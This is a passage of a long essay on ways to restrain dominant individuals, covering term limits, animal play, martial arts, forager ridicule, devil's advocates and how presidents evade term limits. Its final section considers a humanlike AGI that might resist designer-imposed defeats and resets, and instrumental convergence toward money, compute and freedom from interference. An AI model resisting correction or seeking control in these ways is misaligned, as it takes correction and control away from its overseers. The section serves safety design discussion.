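Fowler thinks term limits probably do more harm than good for ordinary government. He cites a study that compared the same American state legislators before and after they entered their last permitted term. In that term they sponsored fewer bills, did less in committee and missed more votes. In his own research, he attributes 24 per cent of incumbents' electoral success to the advantages of holding office, and most of the rest to voters preferring their party. Term limits remove that unfair advantage, but they also remove people whom voters would have chosen without it.

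He also gives a good argument on the other side. A powerful senior legislator can bring home public money that a newcomer could not, so voters in each district may re-elect someone they dislike because they would lose that money if they alone chose a replacement. If every district had to change its representative, none would lose seniority relative to the others. The voters' problem is close to the one that a brake on dominance is meant to solve, since the legislator's accumulated power makes removal so expensive for the district.

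Average performance is a poor guide to the value of preventing disasters. A single reckless war or takeover can do more damage than years of slightly weaker administration, but such events are too rare to show up in data on mayors and governors. A society might therefore accept slower growth to reduce the risk of disaster, although nobody has measured how many disasters term limits prevent. Figures from Alt and his colleagues suggest the loss could be large, because losing 0.66 percentage points of growth a year for four years would leave a state's economy nearly 3 per cent smaller. That figure applies only to first-term governors who cannot seek another term, so a two-term limit should reduce growth less over time.

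Term limits can also shift power to people who never face an election. Fowler reports that after states adopt term limits, legislators lose influence to governors, bureaucrats and legislative staff. An adviser who has outlasted several inexperienced politicians may dominate the next one. Anyone using rotation to restrain dominance would have to find out who makes the decisions and apply the rule to them.

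One of Fowler's alternatives is to limit how long a legislator can lead a committee or chamber, rather than how long they can serve. Former leaders would keep their seats and their experience, much as Swiss councillors do after a year as president. They would also have to work alongside successors they could no longer overrule, and would presumably lose some arguments. That might keep them more open to correction than retirement would, though nobody seems to have tested it.

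## Practice losses in play, sparring and staged dissent

For a former leader who stays on a committee, losing an argument is only a small defeat. If small defeats like this kept powerful people open to correction, organisations could avoid the disruption of removing a leader and the kind of distress that forty forced losses caused in mice. Small losses are already common. Young mammals lose to each other in play, boxers lose in sparring, and some organisations appoint a critic to argue against the boss.

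The number of practice losses that would equal one real defeat depends on how much of their effect carries over to serious contests. Under the simple learning rule, one real defeat after five straight wins lowered a competitor's expected chance of winning from 0.84 to 0.67. If a sparring loss counted a tenth as much as a real one, it would take about 11 in a row to produce the same drop. Against a partner who wins half the time, it would take about 34 bouts.

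### Who loses in play fights

A young rat at play tries to reach the nape of its partner's neck. The partner often defends itself by rolling onto its back, which leaves the attacker on top. According to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* (Pellis, Pellis and colleagues, 2022), play differs from serious fighting in that the animals enjoy it and cooperate enough to take turns. A rat with the advantage may give it up (self-handicapping), and its partner can then attack (role reversal).

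According to a popular claim, a small rat will stop playing with a larger one unless it wins about 30 per cent of their bouts. The psychologist Jordan Peterson helped to spread this claim and credited it to Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied play in rats. Human Progress' *Tickling Rats in the Name of Science* reports that a search of Panksepp's original research did not find the claim, though the search could have missed a passage. Panksepp did report that rats about 10 per cent larger than their partners win about 70 per cent of the time, and that they sometimes let the smaller rat win. That leaves the smaller rat with about 30 per cent of the wins, and somebody seems to have mistaken this average for the minimum it needs to keep playing.

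Other figures of 30 per cent may have added to the confusion. *Crying With Laughter*, an article on how researchers should tickle rats, reports that young rats reverse roles in roughly 30 per cent of their play fights. It also warns against treating the rat underneath as the loser, since young rats choose that position as a defence.

Some researchers have proposed a stricter rule, that each partner must have the upper hand about half the time or the play will stop. Erika Bauer and Barbara Smuts tested this in 2007 on adult dogs at a dog park. *Play Behavior in Wolves* reports that they found no even split, and that some pairs were much more lopsided than others. Patricia McConnell, an animal behaviourist, describes a later study in which Smuts and her colleagues examined about 2,000 play bouts between puppies. In the first two litters, 12 of the 15 pairs did not reverse roles evenly. One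 female in the third litter was always on top, and her littermate still preferred to start games with her.

Not all animals hold back when they are winning. *Play Behavior in Wolves* cites a study of Visayan warty pigs, which tended to attack whenever they gained an advantage. Their partners still counter-attacked about 30 per cent of the time. Young gorillas that hit a playmate were the first to run away, possibly to avoid being hit back.

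Play therefore doesn't reliably give the animals that win most any experience of losing. The weaker partner will often keep playing without winning, so the stronger one has little need to give way. The puppy that was always on top got no practice at losing to that littermate.

### Learning how to lose

Play may still teach animals how to cope with a loss. Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001), in *Mammalian play*, suggest that play is "training for the unexpected". Animals at play repeatedly lose control, for instance by falling over or ending up underneath a partner, and then recover. The biologists think this improves an animal's recovery movements and its ability to stay calm in a sudden emergency. They see self-handicapping as a way to create such emergencies on purpose. Pellis (2014), in *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain*, adds that play lets animals experience a loss of control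 in a rewarding setting.

If they are right, animals that have never played should react badly to a real defeat. Van Den Berg and her colleagues kept young rats from social contact during their fourth and fifth weeks, when rats play a great deal (*Play is indispensable for an adequate development of coping with social challenges*, 1999). Once the rats were adults, the researchers put each one into the territory of an aggressive male.

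A normal rat under attack soon takes up a submissive posture, and it keeps still if it later has to return to the territory. The deprived rats were slow to submit and did not keep still when they returned. They also had more of the stress hormones corticosterone and adrenaline in their blood than normally raised rats. But they behaved normally when the threat was an electrified prod, so their problem seems to have been with other rats rather than with danger in general.

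The deprived rats still lost, but they did not yield, and they suffered more for it. This suggests that yielding is partly a learned skill, and that an imposed defeat may not restrain an individual who never learned to yield. The same could be true of a leader who has risen without ever losing, though the rats are only weak evidence for that.

However, the rats missed all contact with other rats, not just play. Experiments that gave young rats an adult companion offer a better comparison. The adults attacked them less than other young rats would have, and the young rats wrestled less and had fewer chances to swap roles. Among rats raised with other young rats, those that swap roles least tend to have poorer social skills and unusual development in the prefrontal cortex. Both sets of findings suggest that turn-taking is the part of play that matters, although poor social skills might also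 cause a rat to swap roles less.

Practice losses would prepare an animal for defeat without making it less dominant. They might even make a later defeat less effective as a brake, because an animal that copes well with losing may recover sooner and compete again, and a loss it has learned to expect should produce less prediction error. Timing may also matter. Van Den Berg's rats missed two weeks of play when they were young, so we can't tell from her experiment whether an adult that has always won can still learn to lose.

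### Sparring and aggression

Martial arts give people regular practice at losing. A judo student who trains with better partners may be thrown dozens of times in an evening. If losing this often reduces the drive to dominate, people who train should be less aggressive than similar people who don't.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Reducing aggression with martial arts* (Harwood, Lavidor and Rassovsky, 2017), which pooled 12 studies of 507 children and teenagers. According to The Psychologist, the researchers found about 300 possible papers and kept only those with a control group and a valid measure of aggression, violence, anger or hostility. Eleven of the 12 studies favoured martial arts.

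Larger samples have produced less favourable results. *Martial arts participation and externalizing behavior in juveniles* (Gubbels et al., 2016) pooled 12 studies of 5,949 young people and found no overall relation between martial arts and externalising behaviour, which includes aggression and delinquency. A later review, *The effect of martial arts training on mental health outcomes*, estimates the reduction in aggression at 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a small increase to a small decrease. It supports martial arts as a way to improve wellbeing.

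Gubbels and colleagues also found that martial artists showed more externalising behaviour in studies where the training was more intense. Intense training presumably involves more losses, so this counts against the idea that frequent small losses make people gentler. Karate, in which many clubs limit contact, was less related to such behaviour than judo. Martial artists behaved about as well as team players and people who did no sport, but worse than people in other individual sports.

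Self-selection makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. Some children take up judo because they like fighting, and some parents send an aggressive child in the hope that it will help. Either would make martial arts look worse than they are. But children who can't bear losing may soon give up, which would make long-term students look better. Keen fighters may also train hardest, and that alone could explain the result on intensity.

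Besides losing, students at a good club learn to bow, obey the instructor and control their strength, and many teachers add a philosophy of restraint. Michael Trulson tried to separate the effects of the teaching and the fighting in an experiment he published in 1986. He put delinquent teenage boys into three groups for six months. One learned traditional tae kwon do, including its philosophy, another learned only the fighting techniques, and the third played other sports. The boys in the traditional group became less aggressive, while those who learned only to fight became more so.

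Trulson's groups were very small, but a newer randomised trial also tested the teaching. In Fung and Lee (2018), some aggressive schoolchildren in Hong Kong learned martial skills together with the philosophy behind them, and became less aggressive. *Effects of sports intervention on aggression in children and adolescents* cites the trial as evidence that Chinese martial arts reduce both hot-tempered and calculated aggression. The trial fits Trulson's result, but neither experiment varied how often participants lost. A direct test would give all students the same lessons, pair half with partners they could usually beat and half with partners they couldn't, and measure how they treated other people months later.

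Sparring could also leave a fighter more dominant overall, because a practice loss may lower his confidence a little while raising his ability. Boxers accept losses in the gym because they learn from them and so win more real fights, much as game-playing programs improve by playing against copies of themselves.

### Insulting the hunter's meat

Some foraging peoples meet almost every success with a small humiliation. The anthropologist Richard Lee learned this by accident while living among the !Kung of the Kalahari, who now prefer to be called the Ju/'hoansi. *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (Lee, 1969) describes how he bought them an enormous ox for a Christmas feast. For days, visitors told him that it was old and thin, a "bag of bones". A man known for his fierceness warned that hungry guests might fight over the meat. Lee looked for a second animal, lost his temper several times and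 thought about spending Christmas alone in the bush. When a friend cut into the carcass, the fat was about two inches thick, and everyone except Lee burst out laughing.

They did the same to each other. A man who had killed a large animal was supposed to come home quietly and say he had seen only a tiny one. The people who went to help him carry it complained about being dragged out for a pile of bones, and he had to agree with them. Tomazo, a hunter and healer, told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief and of others as his servants, and that "someday his pride will make him kill somebody". So they call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle".

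Tomazo's explanation contains the first two premises of the case for brakes, that success makes a man domineering and that humbling him makes him less so. The insult comes right after a success, before his pride can build over several, and the band keeps both the meat and the hunter's skill.

It is less clear that the insults lower a hunter's opinion of himself. He has seen that the animal is fat, and he knows his friends would have insulted any kill, so a Bayesian learner in his place would learn nothing about its own ability from the insults. They may instead deny him public credit and remind him that the others would oppose him if he tried to give orders.

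Christopher Boehm built a general theory on the second possibility. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) describes a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which followers act together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. People still desire power, but a coalition holds that desire down. Ridicule is the mildest of its methods. The article lists cases in which communities killed men who tried to dominate them, and reports that a !Kung community might execute "extremely aggressive men". Ridicule backed by the threat of death is hardly a practice loss, because the hunter's safety may depend on how he takes it.

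In his later book, Boehm describes another !Kung custom that may restrain good hunters as much as the insults do. The owner of the first arrow to hit an animal gets credit for the kill and has to distribute the meat. Hunters often swap arrows, so the owner may be someone who stayed at home. This spreads credit almost at random and keeps the best hunters from distributing the meat every time. Unlike the insults, the custom takes away part of the hunter's win and doesn't require anyone to pretend.

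Boehm also describes a small, unstaged defeat. Inuttiaq, an assertive man who led prayers in an Inuit band in northern Canada, tried to make his congregation stand at certain points in the service. At first they obeyed, but then more and more of them stayed seated until he gave up. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with his family, saw that the defeat did him very little harm. He kept his role, and the band still thought him a fine person. But he learned that he couldn't give orders, because people really had stopped obeying him.

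Foragers use ridicule, among other methods, to stay equal. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 666 paragraphs of ethnography on four African groups. The San, who include the !Kung, and the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest relied heavily on ridicule. The Mbuti exaggerated their mockery more and more until even its target laughed, which kept resentment down. The Hadza of Tanzania depended more on moving away from domineering people and on every man owning poisoned arrows. The !Kung who settled in one place developed centralised leaders and differences in wealth, which suggests that ridicule worked partly because people could leave.

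Anthropologists disagree about how equal such groups are and why. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, find inequalities in leadership, gender, reproduction and several other areas, and they attribute levelling to people protecting their own status, food and freedom. Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, similarly attributes the insults to envy. The custom can still act as a brake under either view, since envious neighbours can restrain a hunter as well as public-spirited ones can, and envy may be more dependable because nobody has to organise it.

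People can envy prestige as well as dominance. Cheng (2020) proposes that people evolved to resist coercion while accepting leaders they respect. Yet the !Kung insult a hunter who has bullied nobody and has just fed the camp, which lowers his prestige before it can turn into dominance. Thomson and colleagues note that a successful hunter might stop hunting for a while to let other men get the attention, which could leave the camp with less meat. A company that treated its best engineers this way might lose them.

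### Appointed critics

Organisations sometimes try to build such resistance into their decisions by naming a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured plan regardless of personal opinion. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two other people also preferred a low amount. In some groups, a third person wanted a high amount. Some participants believed this person meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers programmed all the arguments in advance, and the dissenter's words were identical in both cases.

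After the discussion, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for the view they already held, whereas hearing the same words from an authentic dissenter led people to consider more than one side. In a later experiment, also published in 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues counted and rated the solutions that groups produced. This time some participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Authentic dissenters did better than every kind of devil's advocate, including those who really held the view they were arguing for.

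That last comparison is the most damaging to the case for staged dissent. Doubts about sincerity can't fully explain the result, because some of the advocates were known to be sincere. Being asked to play the part seems to be enough to weaken the challenge. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that this is partly because people can't argue properly with someone who is pretending. They can ask a real dissenter why she believes something, and she may refuse to back down, whereas an advocate's job ends with the meeting. Nemeth adds that even a dissenter who is wrong can free other people to disagree with a majority.

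These experiments used ordinary members of small groups with no position to defend, so the results may not apply exactly to a chief executive. Devil's advocates also have some uses. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which two sides argue for opposing plans, but they took longer. The experiment did not compare either kind of staged dissent with genuine dissent.

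The !Kung insults were also staged, but by Lee's account they worked, perhaps because the disapproval behind them was real. Nobody believed that the meat was bad, but the hunter knew that the people making the jokes would not accept him if he boasted. A devil's advocate may argue very well, but usually nobody in the room is committed to the arguments and nothing happens to a leader who ignores them.

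A leader who overrules a devil's advocate has won another argument, which should raise the leader's confidence under the simple learning rule. Staged dissent becomes a practice loss only if the critic sometimes gets a decision changed. That requires a leader willing to give way or a rule that gives the critic some power, such as the right to delay a takeover until the board has answered in writing. Louis Howe had no such right over Franklin Roosevelt. He was an old friend who meant what he said, and no board could have appointed a replacement when he died.

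The side that runs an exercise can cancel its own defeat, even when the opposition is fully committed. In 2002 the American military ran a large war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, used missiles and small boats to sink sixteen American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do, and the American side went on to win. They had some excuse, because thousands of troops were waiting to carry out the rest of the exercise.

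## How leaders escape term limits and what makes them leave

A term limit can restrain a president only if he can't change it first. Presidents near the end of their last term often can change it, because they have a loyal majority in parliament and judges who owe them their jobs.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest count of attempts to get around these limits. It covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose last permitted term was due to end between 2000 and 2018. At least a third of those who reached the end of that term tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried. Of the 60 attempts, 40 succeeded.

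Versteeg and colleagues had to judge what counted as an attempt to stay in office. They included any president who took a formal step, such as starting a constitutional amendment or going to court. For less formal proposals, they looked for concrete action by the president and for unrest in response. They left out Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who admitted that he had wanted to stay but did nothing because he knew he would fail. Their figures therefore probably undercount the presidents who wanted to stay.

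*Constitutional End Games*, by the law professors Dixon and Landau (2020), cites the same research but says that presidents try to evade their limits in roughly 25 per cent of cases. It divides the 60 attempts by all 234 occasions on which a constitution required a president to leave, which gives 26 per cent. Versteeg and colleagues get at least one-third because they count only presidents who were still in office when their time ran out. That group had at most about 180 members, and the rest had presumably died, resigned or lost power earlier. The one-third figure is the better guide to whether limits restrain presidents, since a president who dies in his first term never has to choose whether to obey them.

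### Five ways round a limit

None of the 60 attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright, as some earlier leaders had done. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because term limits are unusually clear. It is obvious when a president has overstayed, whereas governments can argue about what free speech means. China's government routinely violates the free speech clause of its constitution and has never amended that clause. But in 2018 the legislature amended the constitution to let Xi Jinping serve more than ten years, with 2,958 of 2,964 votes in favour.

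| Route | What the president does | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Removes the limit, adds a term or lengthens terms | 40 | 25 |
| New constitution | Claims that terms under the old one don't count | 5 | 5 |
| Courts | Gets judges to interpret the limit away | 6 | 5 |
| Controlled successor | Puts an ally in office and governs through him | 6 | 2 |
| Delayed election | Postpones the vote, usually by citing instability | 3 | 3 |

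These are main routes only, and some presidents combined several.

All 16 attempts to abolish a limit by amendment succeeded, but 11 of the 15 that asked for one more term failed. Asking for less probably didn't cause the failures, since presidents strong enough to abolish a limit usually do so and weaker ones ask for less. The categories are also rough. President Bakili Muluzi of Malawi first tried to abolish his limit and lost, so the researchers must have classified him by his second, milder proposal.

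Paul Kagame's amendment in Rwanda met almost no opposition. About 3.6 million of some six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let him run again. In 2015 a referendum approved the change with 98 per cent of the vote, and it could keep him in office until 2034. Kagame waited until after the vote to announce that he would stand, and said he didn't think the country needed "an eternal leader". The public seemed to offer him the job freely, which suggests prestige, but where people are afraid to object, a petition can't show whether a leader's support comes from prestige or dominance.

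Omar al-Bashir of Sudan used new constitutions to restart the count of his years in office. He seized power in 1989, and the constitutions of 1998 and 2005 each limited a president to ten years. Neither counted the years he had already ruled, which came to 16 by 2005. In Bolivia, the constitutional court decided in 2013 that Evo Morales's first term didn't count because it had begun before the 2009 constitution.

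Judges can also remove a limit without a new constitution. Versteeg and her colleagues describe in Defense One (2020) how Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua persuaded a court that term limits violated his human rights. Courts in Bolivia and Honduras later accepted similar arguments. A leader can also step down and control the successor. The best-known example is Dmitry Medvedev, who held the Russian presidency from 2008 to 2012 while Vladimir Putin, as prime minister, kept much of the power.

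The claim that nobody ignored the constitution depends on a generous reading of some cases. Mamadou Tandja of Niger was due to leave office in 2009, and the constitution barred any amendment to its term limit. When the constitutional court blocked his referendum on staying longer, he replaced the judges, ruled by decree and held the vote anyway. He cited an emergency power that required parliament's approval, but he had already dissolved parliament.

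"Success" also means only that a president stayed past the date he should have left. Tandja won his referendum, but the army overthrew him six months later. Al-Bashir lost power to his own army in 2019, and so did Morales after a disputed election that year. Some leaders who evade a limit give up a safe departure and face a dangerous one a few years later.

### Why attempts fail

Fifteen of the 40 amendment attempts failed. In 12 of them, the president met unexpected resistance. His own party turned against him in two, in Zambia and Nigeria, and a court stopped only one, in Colombia.

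In 2017, Paraguay's President Horacio Cartes seemed certain to win a constitutional amendment that would let presidents run again. His party controlled both chambers of Congress, and two former presidents from other parties supported the amendment because they also wanted to run again. After the Senate passed it, thousands of people protested and some set fire to the Congress building. One protester died. Political parties, journalists' associations and the Catholic Church had also come out against the amendment, and Cartes first announced that he was backing down in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción.

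Blaise Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years and had already argued his way around one term limit when he tried to change another in 2014. Former allies formed an opposition party, tens of thousands of people demonstrated and protesters burned the parliament. The army then forced him to resign. In Malawi, Muluzi bribed politicians and used his party's youth militia to intimidate opponents, but his first bill to stay in office fell three votes short after eight members of his own party campaigned against it. By the time he proposed a single extra term, several businessmen had joined the opposition and helped restrain him, because they hoped a new president would give them more government contracts.

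Versteeg and colleagues explain these surprises with an idea from the economist Timur Kuran. People who fear a government pretend to support it, so neither the president nor the public knows how many opponents he has. A small protest can then grow very quickly as people discover that others agree with them. A proposed amendment also gives scattered opponents a shared cause and a date to organize around.

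Hubris would make such a misjudgement more likely. Of the 12 presidents who met unexpected resistance, four backed down quickly. The other eight pressed on, often by harassing their critics, and caused serious unrest. Their persistence could be a sign of hubris, but a calm leader with a lot to lose might do the same.

Parties can enforce term limits even where elections are unfair. Mexico's ruling party held the presidency for about seventy years, yet its presidents left after a single six-year term. Ambitious politicians stayed loyal because they knew the presidency would become vacant. The party remained dominant even though this system restrained each president.

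Colombia's constitutional court is the only one in the survey that stopped a president. In 2010 it rejected a referendum that would have let Álvaro Uribe seek a third term, and he left office although his approval was 90 per cent in some polls. Courts helped the president far more often, and they played some part in 30 per cent of the successful evasions.

These counts may understate what courts and constitutions do. A president who expects judges to stop him, or who knows he can't get a two-thirds majority, may never try, and so would not be counted among the failures. Senegal is also a more recent exception. In February 2024 its parliament postponed the election for President Macky Sall's successor by almost ten months. The constitutional council overturned the delay within two weeks, amid protests, and Sall left office in April.

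### The record since 2018

El Salvador's Legislative Assembly voted 57 to 3 on 31 July 2025 to abolish presidential term limits (AP, 2025). It also extended terms from five to six years and ended run-off elections (International IDEA, *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election*, 2025). The Assembly cut short President Nayib Bukele's current term so that he can stand under the new rules in 2027.

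Bukele had already used the courts to get around a constitutional ban on second terms. His party selected new Supreme Court justices, who ruled in 2021 that he could run again, and he won by a huge margin in 2024, AP reports. In *From Term Limits to No Limits*, Olmedo (2025) argues that the latest reform violates "eternity clauses", parts of the constitution that are meant to be unamendable. Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025) notes that most foreign governments have kept quiet, partly because Bukele is so popular. The kind of resistance that defeated Cartes is unlikely while most voters want the president to stay.

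Zimbabwe's president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, came to power in 2017 when the army removed Robert Mugabe, who had ruled for almost four decades. The constitution allowed Mnangagwa two five-year terms, and he promised to leave in 2028. In July 2026 he signed an amendment that lengthens terms to seven years, keeping him in office until 2030, as allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026) reports. Future presidents will be chosen by parliament rather than by voters. Mnangagwa called the change a "collective decision", according to The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa defends Zimbabwe's term extension* (2026), which also mentions legal challenges.

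Mnangagwa won partly by weakening the opposition beforehand. The amendment needed 54 votes in the Senate. The ruling party had 33, and its usual allies, 18 traditional chiefs and two representatives of disabled people, brought the total to 53. The remaining votes came from opposition senators loyal to Sengezo Tshabangu, who had taken control of their party with help from the government and the courts and recalled more than 20 of its legislators. The Zimbabwean's *Senate passes constitutional amendments to extend Mnangagwa's term* (2026) reports that only four senators voted against. The lower house approved the changes by 226 votes to 41. The lawyer Doug Coltart fears that presidents could now claim a new seven-year term each time parliament elects them, according to The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote* (2026).

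Many African presidents leave on time. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023), updated in June 2024, lists 14 countries whose leaders modified or eliminated a term limit and 18 that have upheld theirs. In 14 of those 18, a president left on reaching the limit, as Daniel arap Moi did in Kenya, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf in Liberia and Muhammadu Buhari in Nigeria. In the other four, leaders challenged the limit and failed. Leaders in countries that uphold limits had been in power for an average of five years, while leaders who had evaded them had been in power for a median of 16.

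How leaders gain power seems to affect whether they evade term limits. Ten of the 14 African leaders who evaded them came to power through a coup, a civil war or military support. But worldwide, leaders who first took office through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 evasion attempts that Versteeg and colleagues counted.

In the United States, a constitutional amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. Shortly before the midterm elections of November 2026, Donald Trump said he would like to run again but acknowledged that the Twenty-Second Amendment prevents it, according to Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*. Dixon and Landau warn that a limit this hard to amend may tempt a president to try to get around it in another way, such as packing the courts.

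### What happens to leaders after office

Dixon and Landau call a president's choice whether to obey a lifetime ban an "end game" problem. A president who obeys loses all the power and privileges of office immediately, and some also risk prison. The reward is a better reputation, which may never come.

In *Which Way Out?* (2008), the political scientist Hein Goemans found that leaders who lose power under the normal rules usually keep their freedom, while those removed by force are far more likely to face exile, prison or death. In an earlier book, *War and Punishment* (2000), he argued that the fear of punishment can prolong wars. A leader who expects severe punishment after even a modest defeat has reason to gamble on victory, because a disastrous defeat would be little worse.

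Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans extended this argument in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011). They found that leaders in danger of a coup or revolt are more likely to start international conflicts, since fighting might keep them in power. Leaders who expect to lose office through an election have more to lose from war and less to gain. Both books are about war, so applying them to term limits is an inference, but evading a limit is a similar gamble. A 2016 study by Alexandre Debs, cited by Versteeg and colleagues, is more directly relevant. It found that leaders are more likely to step down if they know they will be treated well afterwards.

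It is hard to guarantee that presidents who step down will be safe from prosecution. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia gave up his attempt at a third term in 2001, and his chosen candidate, Levy Mwanawasa, succeeded him. Within two years parliament had lifted Chiluba's immunity and prosecutors had charged him with theft, though a court acquitted him in 2009. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania stepped down in 2019, although members of his party wanted to abolish the limit. An old ally replaced him, and Abdel Aziz later went to prison for corruption. Such prosecutions may be justified, but they give other presidents a reason to stay. They also help explain why presidents rarely manage to govern through a successor, who gains real power on taking office and no longer needs a patron.

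### When evasion pays

A president who tries to stay will end up with either the value of staying or the value of a failed attempt. If p is the chance of success, trying is worthwhile when

p × (value of staying) + (1 − p) × (value if caught) > exit value

Exit value is what the president can expect to have after leaving on time. Rearranging gives the chance of success above which evasion pays:

p > (exit value − value if caught) / (value of staying − value if caught)

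Suppose a president values staying in office at 100, being caught trying to stay at 0, and leaving on time at 10. An attempt to stay is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If a pension, physical safety and public respect raise the value of leaving to 60, the chance of success must be above 60 per cent.

| Value of staying | Exit value | Value if caught | Chance of success needed (per cent) |
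|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 70 | 60 | 0 | 86 |

Treating presidents who leave on time generously does little good if those who try to stay and fail are treated almost as well. If staying is worth 100 to a president, leaving on time 60, and trying and failing 50, a 20 per cent chance of success is enough to justify trying. The four presidents who withdrew as soon as they met resistance may have lost very little by trying. But if the punishment for failure is harsh, a president whose attempt is failing will have more reason to use violence than to retreat.

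Lowering the value of staying in office also helps. Independent courts and a free press might do this by making it harder for a president to enrich himself or escape investigation. In the last row, reducing that value from 100 to 70 raises the necessary chance from 60 to 86 per cent.

The success rate of two-thirds may overstate a typical president's odds, since most of those who tried presumably liked their chances, and those who left quietly may have faced much worse odds. An exit value of 60 may therefore be enough for some presidents, even though it seems too low when set against that rate. The decision also depends on the chance a president believes he has. An overconfident president with a real chance of 40 per cent might put it at 80 and try anyway. He might also value power so highly for its own sake that no pension could persuade him to leave. Raising the exit value is therefore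 likely to work best on presidents who are neither very overconfident nor very attached to power.

### Making departure attractive

In 2006 Mo Ibrahim, a Sudanese-born telecoms entrepreneur, announced a prize for former African leaders who had come to power democratically, governed exceptionally well and left when their constitution required. The prize originally paid $5 million over ten years and $200,000 a year for life after that. In many years the committee has found no suitable winner.

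The evidence that the prize changes decisions is weak. Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, the first winner, left office in 2005, before the prize existed. Half of the 14 leaders whom the Africa Center lists as the first in their countries to leave on time had also left by then. The Center separately lists 14 countries with modified limits, and in 12 of them the first evasion came after the prize began. This timing isn't a fair test of the prize, because more limits fell due in those years and nobody knows what would have happened without the money. But a ruler who can steal hundreds of millions won't give up office for five million. The prize also excludes bad leaders, who have the most to fear from leaving and whose departure would do the most good.

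In January 2020 Burundi's parliament voted to give President Pierre Nkurunziza about half a million dollars, a villa and an honorary title when he stepped down. He had won a third term in 2015 after a court accepted that his first didn't count towards the limit, and a new constitution in 2018 seemed to allow him more. He did not stand in the 2020 election, but he died before he was due to hand over power. The money may have made little difference, because he had already promised in 2018 to go.

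Dixon and Landau instead propose banning only consecutive re-election, so that a president has to leave after one or two terms but can run again later. Michelle Bachelet governed Chile from 2006 to 2010, sat out a term and governed again from 2014 to 2018. The prospect of returning raises the exit value at no cost to the state. As in Rome, the wait gives rivals time to establish themselves, and the former president has to run without the advantages of office.

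Dixon and Landau's argument rests on examples from several countries and reasoning about incentives, not on a comparison of how often presidents obey each kind of limit. Two of their examples show how a ban on consecutive terms can fail. In one, Putin obeyed the ban in 2008 but kept power as prime minister, returned as president in 2012 and changed the constitution in 2020 so that he could stay until 2036. Dixon and Landau recognise the danger of such shadow presidents and would bar a president's relatives and close associates from succeeding him.

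In the Comoros, the 2001 constitution rotated the presidency among three islands and banned consecutive terms. Azali Assoumani left office in 2006, won it again in 2016 and two years later held a referendum that let him serve two terms in a row. The chance to return may have made it easier for him to leave, but returning also let him remove the ban on consecutive terms.

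## Whether defeats or resets would work on a humanlike AGI

A capable AGI might resist its defeats and resets, as some presidents resist term limits. Suppose for now that it cooperates, entering every contest its designers arrange and letting them erase whatever they like. Whether the defeats and resets would make it less domineering depends first on whether it has a drive to dominate.

### Whether it would want to dominate

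The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador think that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. People tend to assume that the two go together, they argue, because intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors become dominant. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argue that it doesn't supply the goal. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. LeCun and Zador point to Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals. The females live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest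 can mate.

Elephants are good evidence that an intelligent animal need not be domineering. But LeCun and Zador's argument is strongest for a system whose goals people write from scratch, and weaker for an AGI with humanlike social drives, because its designers would be copying drives that natural selection produced.

An AGI could also try to take control even if it did not enjoy having it. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that cared only about curing a disease would have some reason to want more of them. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Such an agent might learn from a defeat that one plan had failed, but control would be just as useful to it afterwards.

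Designers who start from human drives can choose which ones to copy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers four that he thinks matter most. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you. Toward enemies, these drives reverse into Schadenfreude Reward, which makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward, which makes people want to pick fights. Byrnes would keep the first two and leave out the others, which programmers could do by having the AGI treat everyone as a friend.

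He suspects that the wish to be feared has its own brain circuit, and he sees basically no use for it in a safe AGI. This wish is the closest of these drives to dominance. If programmers can leave it out, they have much less need to suppress it with defeats.

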